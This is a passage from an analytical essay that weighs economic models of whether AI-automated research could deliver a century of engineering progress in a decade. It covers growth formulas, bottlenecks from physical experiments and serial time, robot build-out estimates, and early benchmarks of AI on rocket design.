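To reach that rate immediately, S^0.75 must become ten times larger, so research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Effort must then keep growing, because every advance makes the next one harder. To keep technology growing at ten times its old rate, effort must grow ten times as fast as before, or 40% a year. Over ten years, that multiplies effort by another 29. By the end of the decade, research effort must therefore be 21.5 × 29, or about 620, times today's level.

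Assuming an overnight jump of 21.5 times only simplifies the arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if effort instead climbs smoothly from its present level, it has to roughly double every year.

They think AI would supply far more than that. Their calculation starts when AI systems contribute as much thinking to research as all human researchers together. In the conservative scenario, developers can no longer scale up training, but they keep making their algorithms 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the hardware for running AI systems doubles each year. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

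Fivefold growth gives a 50-fold rise in productivity, which MacAskill and Moorhouse equate to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Integrating the equation directly gives about 280 years, or nearly 300 if total effort doubles when AI matches human researchers. The difference hardly matters, because each estimate is roughly three times the century of progress they set out to show.

Their assumption about crowding may even be too cautious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent crowding to a fall in researchers' average ability. The most able people become researchers first, so a growing profession adds less able ones. Copies of an AI system don't get worse as their number rises, which would put λ closer to 1 and make progress faster.

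### Adding laboratories and machines

So far S has consisted only of thinking, as if more thought could stand in for any shortage of equipment or staff to run it. MacAskill and Moorhouse test this by splitting research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P, which cover manual work, laboratories and machines:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists often use for combining inputs. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of US research spending, which is about 70%. If P stays fixed, the exponent on C in the growth formula falls from 0.75 to 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.525. The initial jump in thinking then has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and its later growth has to be 43% faster. To be safe, the two authors raise their requirement for the decade from 1,000 to 10,000 times more AI research effort, which their conservative scenario still exceeds a thousandfold.

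The size of this margin depends on the physical share. The table gives the years of ordinary progress that the same equation produces in ten years, with physical inputs held constant and technology growth starting at 1.25% a year.

| Physical share of research | Thinking doubles each year | Grows 5-fold each year | Grows 25-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 280 | 660 |
| 30% | 47 | 170 | 430 |
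| 50% | 30 | 100 | 280 |
| 70% | 18 | 46 | 140 |

If physical inputs account for 30% of research spending, the conservative scenario delivers well over a century of progress in a decade. At 50% it delivers just over a century, and at 70% less than half a century. The 30% figure is an average over all US research, including software, and it counts a technician who runs a test rig as labour. The physical share is probably larger in much of aerospace and heavy engineering. Duraisamy's guess that AI could address 30% of what holds back aviation would suggest a share near 70%, although he was guessing at bottlenecks, not spending. But physical inputs would be unlikely to stay fixed for ten years if each new laboratory had become enormously more productive.

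The Cobb-Douglas form also makes the generous assumption that better planning of experiments never stops helping. With the same laboratories and ten million times more thinking, total research effort rises about 80,000-fold. An engine maker would get 80,000 times as much useful research from the same test stands and technicians. Economists who doubt that thinking can replace experiments this easily use other forms, in which the scarce input limits total research effort.

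MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons for expecting a century of progress in a decade anyway, and the first two apply to engineering. First, AI systems could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and analysing experiments, and so learn far more from each one. Second, AI researchers could be better than human ones, since a single system could master many fields and work on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of lifetimes. Both effects are hard to quantify.

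The third reason is that slow fields don't stop fast ones. Even with no progress at all in medicine or particle physics, they argue, the average could reach a century's worth through mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation. This may rescue their conclusion, but only as a claim about the average across fields. A decade in which mathematics advanced by a century while airliners improved at the old pace would count towards it. They also concede that averaging rates across fields doesn't give economy-wide productivity, because a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

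### Experiments that have to wait their turn

A bigger difficulty is serial time, which extra laboratories can't shorten. In a footnote, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers AI researchers who take on the most easily divided tasks first, until hardly anything is left for newcomers to do except wait. The formula for this case is

growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

The two authors choose the units of S so that, at today's level, 1% more effort still makes progress 0.75% faster. This formula therefore agrees with the original one near the present, but the two diverge as effort grows. Each tenfold increase in effort multiplies the speed of progress by 5.6 in the original formula, but only adds a fixed amount in the logarithmic one. The table shows how many times faster progress would initially be, before ideas become harder to find.

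| Research effort or thinking, compared with today | Original formula | With 30% physical share | Logarithmic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times | 180 | 38 | 6.2 |
| 10 million times | 180,000 | 4,700 | 13 |

The three forms differ by a factor of about two at ten times the effort, but at ten million times, the first and last differ by a factor of more than 10,000. That gap comes entirely from the choice of formula, since both have the same exponent near today's level of effort.

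Under the logarithmic formula, multiplying effort by ten million raises technology growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year. That is only a little more than ten times faster, and MacAskill and Moorhouse write that "the case no longer seems clear". The formula also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so they expect the true result to be lower.

Total progress over the decade is lower than a steady 19.6% growth rate would give, because effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end. The growth rate averages about 10.6% over the ten years, equivalent to about 70 years of ordinary progress. Returning β to 2.4 reduces that to about 35 years. The same fivefold yearly growth in effort therefore yields about 280 years of progress with one formula and 35 with another. Thirty-five years of progress in ten would still be a large acceleration, with a compression factor of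 3.5.

Historical data can't show which formula is right, because the 23-fold growth in US research effort since the 1930s covers only the beginning of the range in the table. Even within that part of the range, economists struggle to distinguish crowding from ideas getting harder to find, because the number of researchers and the level of technology rose together.

MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the logarithmic version to a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell, who has since developed the problem further in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell points out that doubling every input to a car factory gives at least twice as many cars, because the second factory can do exactly what the first one does. Doubling every input to research may not produce twice as many different blueprints, because two teams may write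 the same one.

His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. The original formula allows such a doubling, because a large enough S makes progress arbitrarily fast.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by the number of researchers or by "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. He means tools that let more researchers work usefully at the same time, by dividing the work among them and recombining the results. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the production line, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the standard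 formula holds. If they improve more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve even more slowly, research speeds up only to a higher steady rate.

He thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, so old data contain little information about the other limit. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share all their records. He expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical copies make the same mistakes, and he suggests a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

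Trammell proposes measuring this effect by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate each other's work. An engineering version would need to include physical tests, because computer experiments alone would leave out the serial time that matters most for engines or aircraft.

### Whether automated research would supply the effort

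Under the more favourable formulas, a century of progress in a decade depends on AI research effort growing several-fold every year of that decade. Recent trends are at least that fast. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) estimate that each year hardware improves 1.5-fold, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power about elevenfold a year, which they round down to ten. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a given AI workload to fall at least fourfold a year. Fourfold annual growth in effort would give about 230 years of progress in a decade under the original formula, and 140 with a 30% physical share.

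The starting point may also be closer than it sounds. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated that OpenAI's computers could replace 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. They divided the company's capacity to generate text, about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI system uses on a day's worth of a researcher's work. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's.

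MacAskill and Moorhouse count about ten million human researchers worldwide, so the central estimate is twice that. The 21.5-fold increase they calculate would require the equivalent of about 215 million researchers, slightly above the top of the range for one company. But engineering would have to compete for OpenAI's computers with the company's customers and its own AI research.

AI research matters here because better AI systems could do more of it, producing still better systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that this feedback loop could outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β, from the same idea production function, is above 1, because each improvement then adds more research capacity than the next one requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse's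 values give an r of 0.31 for the whole economy, while Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

They use the averages of those estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that fully automated AI research would make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both averages are uncertain. In two of the three areas, the 90% interval for r extends below 1. A λ of 1.40 would also mean that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which is the opposite of crowding. With λ at 0.75 and the same ratio of λ to β, the tenfold speed-up would take about two and a half years. Computing power also grew quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from bigger computers.

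In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether the loop already sustains itself. They track AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency, so the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, or raise research productivity by about 15% per point.

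Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive with AI after its models had gained 16 points, and 9% compounded over 16 points gives a factor of four. The researchers note that such self-reports are probably too high, so the true gain may be smaller, but they also think it is rising. The threshold would be 11% rather than 15% if returns to research effort were as high as Chan and colleagues' averages imply.

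MacAskill and Moorhouse left the loop out of their conservative scenario for a century of progress in a decade, so a loop that falls short doesn't refute it. That scenario needs AI to match human researchers, and then needs ordinary gains in algorithms and hardware to continue for another ten years. A loop that falls short does make their aggressive scenario less likely in the near term.

Neither estimate measures engineering ability directly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making an algorithm run faster, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. AI systems can check their own work on algorithms within minutes, so progress there might accelerate while skill at designing pumps or turbine blades improves at its old rate for lack of data. A narrow advance could still improve other abilities, for instance if an AI system discovered how to learn from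 far fewer examples.

Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an explosion in AI ability. But they write that even AI systems better than people at everything may not speed up other technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulatory compliance all take time.

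## Models in which the slowest research tasks set the pace

Economists who reject the Cobb-Douglas form for research usually treat research tasks as complements, so doing much more of one achieves little unless the others increase too. For example, a team that can test only five turbine blades a year gains little from software that designs a thousand a day.

A tenfold speed-up is possible in these models, but whether it happens depends mainly on how many research tasks AI can do, and much less on how well it does them.

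### Averages that favour the weakest task

In the talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), the economist Benjamin Jones described how slow tasks limit overall progress as "Bottlenecks kill infinities." Suppose an engine project has two equally important tasks, design and testing, and each runs at speed 1. AI then makes design infinitely fast. The project's speed would be infinite if it were the ordinary average of the two speeds, but still 1 if it were the lower of the two. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result, gives 1/((0 + 1)/2), or 2.

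His model of research appears in Jones (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. It covers all these averages with one formula:

rate of progress = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

Z is whatever the research is meant to improve, such as an engine's fuel efficiency, and r(j) is the output of research task j. The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ allows progress to become easier or harder as Z rises. The exponent θ determines how strong the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1 the bracket is an ordinary average, and at θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest task counts. Jones assumes θ is below zero, so no task can be left out.

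People can do every task, while machines can do a share γ of them. Here "machines" covers AI along with microscopes, wind tunnels and everything else a laboratory buys instead of labour. M is the machines' average productivity at their tasks and H is people's productivity at theirs. A unit of machine input costs μ and a unit of labour costs w. The laboratory divides a fixed budget D among the tasks in whatever way gives the fastest progress, which leads to Jones's main equation:

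growth rate of Z = ζ · Z^(φ−1) · D / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1−γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ−1)

μ/M is the effective cost of having a machine do one unit of a task, and w/H is the effective cost of having a person do it. Progress is fast when the weighted average of these costs is low.

In these models, making machines 1% more productive speeds up progress by 1% times their share of research spending. About a third of research spending in the US and other rich countries goes on things other than labour, so the gain is about a third of 1%. This is probably too high for AI, because much of that third pays for buildings and materials. The gain also shrinks as machines improve, because laboratories spend a smaller share of their budgets on tasks that have become cheaper.

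### The ceiling

The same equation shows what happens when machines become limitlessly good. If people do everything, γ is 0 and the denominator is just w/H. If machines take over a share γ and M grows without limit, μ/M approaches zero and the first term in the bracket vanishes. The denominator becomes (1−γ)^(1/b) · w/H. Dividing the second growth rate by the first gives the largest possible speed-up over all-human research:

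ceiling = (1−γ)^(−1/b) = (1−γ)^(−(1−1/θ))

| Share of tasks AI takes over | Weaker bottlenecks (θ = −1/2) | Harmonic mean (θ = −1) | Strictest bottlenecks (θ → −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 68% | 31 | 10 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 99% | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 |

With θ = −1, automating half the tasks can make progress at most four times faster, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating about 68% of them. With the strictest bottlenecks, automating half the tasks can at most double the pace, and a tenfold speed-up requires automating 90%. The limits in this strictest case are the same as those from Amdahl's law.

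The model gives higher figures than Amdahl's law in the other columns partly because it lets money move between tasks. When AI does half the tasks at almost no cost, the laboratory spends its whole budget on the other half and gets twice as much of that work done. With θ = −1, removing half the weak links contributes a factor of two and moving the money contributes another, which together give the fourfold ceiling.

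The second factor assumes that extra money speeds up the remaining tasks, which fails when a task takes a fixed amount of time. Doubling the budget for a six-month endurance test pays for two tests, but each still takes six months. If extra money can't speed up any of the remaining tasks, the ceiling at θ = −1 falls from (1−γ)^(−2) to (1−γ)^(−1). Automating half the tasks then allows at most a twofold speed-up rather than a fourfold one, and a tenfold speed-up again requires automating 90% of them. With the strictest bottlenecks, research doesn't speed up at all until AI takes over the last slow task. In real engineering, extra money helps somewhat, since a team with a queue of designs can get through them faster with a second test rig.

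### Starting from today's laboratories

Laboratories already use machines, so a ceiling measured against all-human research overstates what is left to gain. Jones also calculates the speed-up from today's starting point, assuming a third of spending goes to machines. In all his results for limitless AI, the ceiling is u^(−(1−1/θ)), where u is the share of today's spending that goes to tasks AI doesn't improve. The table uses θ = −1, and its second and fourth rows apply this formula to cases Jones doesn't calculate.

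| Tasks that become limitlessly productive | Spending on the rest | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Half of machine tasks | 83% | 1.4 |
| 90% of human tasks, no existing machine tasks | 40% | 6.3 |
| All machine tasks and a quarter of human tasks | 50% | 4 |
| 90% of human tasks, half of machine tasks | 23% | 18 |
| All machine tasks and 90% of human tasks | 7% | 225 |

The second and last rows both assume that AI does nine-tenths of what researchers and engineers do now. The ceiling of 225 also requires every test stand, furnace and wind tunnel to become limitlessly productive. If this equipment stays as it is, the ceiling is about 6, even though money can move freely.

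AI with limited productivity can get near these figures if it covers enough tasks. Jones calculates what a tenfold speed-up would require with θ = −1, assuming machines now do half of all tasks and also improve at the tasks they already do. If AI takes over about half of the remaining human tasks, machines must be almost infinitely productive. At 60% they must become about 100 times more productive, and at 80% only about 10 times. Progress therefore speeds up more when AI is fairly good at many engineering tasks than when it is exceptionally good at a few.

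Even the smallest ceiling in the table, a speed-up of 1.44, would matter over a long period. It would raise productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, and Jones notes that 150 years at that rate would make people about 50 times richer. But a century of progress would still take about 70 years.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

Much depends on θ, and there is little evidence about its value. Jones relies mainly on his own work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, in which they estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found values below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. However, they measured how team members' contributions combine. Design and physical testing could be harder or easier to substitute for each other than two co-authors' skills.

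Jones also points to computers. By his figures, the computing that a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10¹⁷ over five decades, while productivity across the economy roughly tripled. A different economist, Charles Jones, makes the same comparison with transistors in *AI and Our Economic Future*. He thinks it quite possible that AI will speed up growth, but expects hard-to-improve tasks to slow the acceleration.

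The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, an input that takes 2% of spending and becomes 10¹⁷ times more productive multiplies output by (10¹⁷)^0.02, or about 2.2. So even this generous formula predicts a modest gain when the input's share of spending is small. The example shows that a huge gain in one ability need not raise overall output by nearly as much, but it isn't enough to determine whether θ is −1 or close to zero.

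### A ceiling that rises

Jones's ceiling takes the share of automated tasks as given. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, studies what happens as that share grows. It describes production in such models as "weak link" because the scarcest input limits total output. If AI automates some research tasks and then stops, progress speeds up for a while, but the long-run growth rate stays the same as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. If AI automates a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the same number of researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth is permanently faster. If AI automates all the tasks, growth explodes.

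How fast AI's share of the tasks grows therefore matters as much as its current level. With θ = −1, the ceiling rises tenfold in a decade if AI takes over about 11% of the remaining tasks every year. Achieving a century of progress in a decade takes more than a tenfold rise, because ideas get harder to find. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula, research effort must reach about 620 times today's level by the end of the decade. If humans do all the tasks at the start, the ceiling reaches that level only when AI does about 96% of them.

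In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated that the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, less than a sixth of the 11% above. This figure covers production in general rather than research.

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that machines have improved at any given task at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people. Most of the benefit of automation came from giving machines more tasks. Had firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they calculate, private business would have lost all of its later TFP growth. Their figures for the shares of tasks automated come from asking ChatGPT, which they call the weak link in their results. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the loss would be 45% of TFP growth. That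 loss is still large, which supports the view that the range of tasks machines can do matters more than excellence at a few.

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, growth accelerates slowly, with output per person 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 19% above it in 2060. Growth eventually becomes explosive in a version of the model where machines end up doing every task, and ends at 0.5% a year in a version where 3% of tasks stay human forever. Yet the two versions look almost the same for 75 years.

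This forecast assumes that AI will automate tasks at the same pace as earlier machines. The two economists fitted their model to data on tractors, industrial robots and office software. If AI can learn a whole profession's tasks within a few years, the result no longer follows. The paper is also a draft, and they expect its numbers to change.

Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at a fixed set of tasks, and these results don't depend on that pace. Infinite productivity in all software, about 2% of the US economy, would raise output by only 2%. In cognitive work worth a third of the economy, it would raise output by 50%. Benjamin Jones gets a multiple of 2.25, rather than 1.5, from the same one-third share and the same θ of −1. Jones and Tonetti get a smaller multiple because they hold the other inputs fixed, so their figure is closer to what happens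 when money can't speed up the remaining tasks.

Progress in AI research itself may speed up more quickly. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives the same ceiling for AI research but lets the automated share of tasks grow as AI improves. He estimates that growth from the length of software and research tasks that AI systems can complete. In 49% of his simulations, progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and chips. In the rest, the cost of running AI usually falls too slowly, and this is a more common obstacle than too many tasks remaining unautomated. He leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and his simulations involve no physical testing.

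### Saturating returns to intelligence

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, draw the line between physical work and intelligence instead of between people and machines. Physical work changes the world, and intelligence makes those changes less wasteful. Total output Y combines physical output P and intelligence I:

Y = [τP^θ + (1−τ)I^θ]^(1/θ)

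Here τ is the weight on physical work, and θ has the same meaning as before. With θ below zero and P fixed, the second term vanishes as I grows, and Y levels off at τ^(1/θ) · P. If P and I have equal weight, start out equal and combine as a harmonic mean, output at most doubles, however much intelligence grows. The two researchers call this intelligence saturation. For example, perfect control could eliminate waste in a car factory, but its presses and paint ovens would still work at the speed they were built for.

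The evidence offered for these models varies in quality. In one study, cognitive ability stops rising with pay among the top few per cent of earners and even falls slightly. This is weak evidence about a system that can compare millions of designs, because the study covers only the narrow range of human ability. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured is also cited, but it could come entirely from ideas getting harder to find, which would happen even if thinking and experiments were perfect substitutes.

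Information technology is a closer parallel. It made storing and processing information vastly cheaper, but added no more than about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Kording and Marinescu also cite surveys in which office chatbots saved workers a few per cent of their time. Those surveys cover the chatbots of a few years ago, not AI agents that complete long projects on their own.

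Kording and Marinescu say that their result depends on θ being below zero. If intelligence can substitute for physical work, output keeps rising as AI improves. How far it can do so is a practical question for many engineering tasks, such as how many crash tests a carmaker can replace with simulations.

### Different ceilings for different fields

Duraisamy bases his estimates of 90% for pure mathematics and 30% for commercial aviation on five kinds of obstacle that slow a field. AI mainly helps with two of them, insight and routine work such as cleaning data or writing simple code. It helps less with the other three: experiments, buildings and capital, and proving that something works and is safe. Duraisamy gives no figure for drugs and materials, where AI might propose a candidate in hours but making and testing it still takes years. He expects fusion energy to face some of the same obstacles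 as aviation, at least if the aim is usable power.

For the same shares, Jones's formula with θ = −1 raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times for mathematics, but only from 1.4 times to 2 times for aviation. For aviation to speed up tenfold in Jones's model, AI would have to handle 68% of what holds it back, more than double Duraisamy's guess. The shares are one engineer's rough judgement, so the ranking of fields is more reliable than the numbers.

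### Better experiments and simulations

Aghion and colleagues describe one way past the ceiling. Brilliant AI could invent better ways of doing physical work, and so speed up tasks it can't do itself. Jones holds people's productivity at the remaining tasks, H, fixed, but in his equation the ceiling is proportional to H. With θ = −1 and half the tasks automated, the ceiling is 4. If AI also helped people get 2.5 times as much out of each remaining task, the ceiling would be 10.

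AI could reduce the number of physical tests needed by choosing better experiments. An engine company may run dozens of tests that mostly confirm what it expected. An AI system could pick the few that would best separate good designs from bad ones, and place the sensors where they would collect the most useful data. How much this helps depends on whether AI can judge which ideas are worth testing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), two of the researchers interviewed thought that AI would produce ideas easily but struggle to tell the good from the bad.

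The pace of progress also depends on whether small experiments can replace full-scale ones. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studied this for AI research, using data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. It concluded that the answer depends heavily on whether progress requires experiments on the largest models. If it does, a shortage of computing power may hold research back even after AI does all the thinking. Engineers face a similar problem because tests on scale models and single components often miss faults that appear only in the complete machine.

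Simulation works differently, by moving tasks from the physical side to the side that AI can do. The effect is powerful near the top of the range. With θ = −1, increasing AI's share of tasks from 68% to 90% raises the ceiling from 10 to 100. But a simulation needs measurements to be trustworthy. Duraisamy estimates that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from data that took perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to produce. AI weather forecasting likewise depends on more than 50 years of simulators and sensor readings. Few engineering fields have public records on that scale, and companies rarely share their test failures.

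New tools can also create new work. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computing transformed particle physics, but people still do a large share of its important tasks. The share of tasks AI can do may therefore rise more slowly than the growth in its abilities suggests.

### Building more physical capacity

The most ambitious reply is that AI could expand the physical economy until laboratories and factories are no longer scarce. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar sketch how this could happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They expect the expansion to have three stages.

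In the first, AI directs human workers, using cameras and sensors to coach each one and reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. They get this figure by multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs, then rounding the result. The factors probably overlap, since the best firms owe part of their productivity to better workers and equipment. Retraining millions of office workers for factory jobs would also take years.

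In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long it would take to double the number of robots with today's physical technology:

- US manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half of their physical capital. If those goods were all new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might make it two to four times faster.
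- A humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average pace, it would do work worth about $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. The robots would also have to build their own factories, which raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning and design bring it back to about one.

In the third stage, tiny machines build things from the molecular scale up, as Drexler proposed. Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to the maximum rate of growth. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

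The one-year estimate matters most for the next few decades, but both methods behind it are weak. Manufacturers mostly make food, chemicals, cars and other things that can't build a factory, and they would need time to switch to making machine tools. The robot calculation values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if robots became plentiful. Neither method counts the mines, power stations and chip plants that would also have to double. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar give the estimate as "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

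If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows about 1,000-fold in a decade, compared with 10-fold if it doubles every three years and about 3-fold if it doubles every six. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper to make, and estimate that the stock must double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Kording and Marinescu are less optimistic, citing figures that show the price of the average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but that the decline has slowed considerably.

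Even a thousandfold increase in robots would speed up only some engineering work. A company could build and test a hundred prototypes at once, which would remove queues and make each failed design less of a setback, but an engine would still take just as long to age. More factories can also produce vast numbers of today's products without improving them, so industry could grow rapidly without making a century of engineering progress.

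### Weighing the objections

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews nine reasons why AI might not bring explosive economic growth, defined as 30% a year or more, and estimates the chance that each would prevent such growth. The estimates are between 10% and 33% each for regulation, scarce physical inputs and slow automation, and below 10% each for unexpectedly hard research and people's preference for human-made goods.

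They use the same formula as Jones for the effect of automating part of the economy, but reach a much more optimistic conclusion, partly because they assume more automation. Even with stronger bottlenecks than Jones's (θ = −2), output could rise 32-fold if people kept a tenth of the tasks. If that took ten years, growth would average 41% a year. If people kept a quarter of the tasks, output would rise only eightfold, or 23% a year over a decade, which is below their threshold.

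Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that the objections are correlated. If AI is clever enough to get around one bottleneck, it can probably get around others, so adding up the separate risks exaggerates the total. This is a fair point about shortages of skill or money, but it is less convincing for serial time, because an AI's ability to find new energy sources doesn't shorten a fatigue test.

On physical capital, they note that China's economy has grown about 10% a year for long periods and 15% in its best years, and they think AI could help double the best rate. Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all economic tasks, and they consider any estimate below 20% unreasonably low.

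That condition matters because AI that can do most or all tasks can also run the test rig, build the factory and repair the furnace, which removes many of the bottlenecks in Jones's model. His ceiling applies to AI that can design an engine but can't yet build and test one. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how long AI will stay at that stage. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on growth and full automation.

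In these models, early progress can also be a misleading guide to later progress. Suppose θ is −1 and AI, starting from no research tasks, takes over another 5% of the total each year. The ceiling is 4 after ten years, just over 11 after fourteen, and 100 after eighteen. It rises faster in later years because each newly automated task removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks. Modest gains in the first decade would therefore fit this path just as well as one on which automation stalls at half the tasks.

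## Tests of AI on engineering design tasks

In Jones's model, how much research speeds up depends mainly on how many tasks AI can do. The most direct evidence of what AI can do in design work comes from benchmarks, which are sets of standard problems scored in a fixed way. In one detailed recent benchmark, the best AI systems nearly always produced designs that passed the basic checks, but few of those designs met every performance target. Scores are rising quickly from one model to the next.

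### How an AI design loop works

An AI system proposes a design, usually as code or a list of dimensions. A simulator computes how the design would behave, a scoring rule turns the result into a number or a list of failed requirements, and the system revises the design and tries again. For a truck bracket, the simulator might compute the stress under a given load, and the score might reward low weight and penalize any spot where the metal would yield.

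Berger, Usama and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-in-the-Loop*, propose a feedback loop for computer-aided design (CAD), in which engineers draw parts as 3D models. They think language models don't understand physics well enough to design reliably, so they use established engineering tools to check each design and feed the results back to the AI, instead of trying to teach a model mechanics from data.

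Speeding up the simulator usually helps more than speeding up the AI. If the AI takes one minute to revise a design and the simulation takes an hour, they can get through about 24 revisions a day. Making the AI ten times faster hardly changes that, but making the simulation ten times faster allows about 200. Extra computers can simulate many designs at once, but each revision still depends on the previous result.

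The simulator's accuracy also matters more than the number of proposals. Suppose the true quality of proposed designs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds a random error with standard deviation σ. The AI simulates n designs and keeps the one with the highest score. If m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a standard bell curve, then

average score of the winner = m(n) · √(1 + σ²)

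average true quality of the winner = m(n) / √(1 + σ²)

The table compares a perfect simulator with one whose errors are as large as the real differences between designs (σ = 1).

| Designs tried | True quality, perfect simulator | True quality, σ = 1 | Simulator's score, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

In a search of a thousand designs, replacing the poor simulator with a perfect one helps almost as much as trying a thousand times as many designs. The poor simulator also overestimates the quality of the winning design, and the error grows as the search gets bigger because more of the designs it overestimates are included.

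Errors in a real simulator can do more harm than bell-shaped ones, because the simulator may be accurate for ordinary designs and badly wrong for a few strange ones. When Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in a physics simulator in the early 1990s, he found that the creatures evolved to exploit any bug that let them gain energy from nothing, even rounding errors. When a simulator has errors like these, a longer search can make the chosen design worse.

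### Rockets

In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) tested the loop on amateur rockets. The language models date from early 2025 and are much weaker than today's, but the test also included a human contestant with several years of experience in university rocket competitions.

The expert and the models chose motors and materials from lists of commercial products, set the dimensions of the body, fins and parachutes, and ran the design in RocketPy, a flight simulator. In one task the rocket had to reach a set altitude, and in the other it had to land at a chosen spot more than 5 kilometres away. Both tasks also gave points for low cost, a gentle landing and staying intact in flight.

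| Best score out of 100 | Altitude task | Landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's first design | 44 | 46 |
| Expert after revisions | 77 | 92 |
| Best model, ten separate designs | 70 | 60 |
| Best model after revisions | 76 | 72 |

The strongest models' first designs scored above 60 on the altitude task, well ahead of the expert's. The expert learned faster from the simulator's feedback and had overtaken them by the fifth design. On the harder landing task, even the best model stayed 20 points behind the expert.

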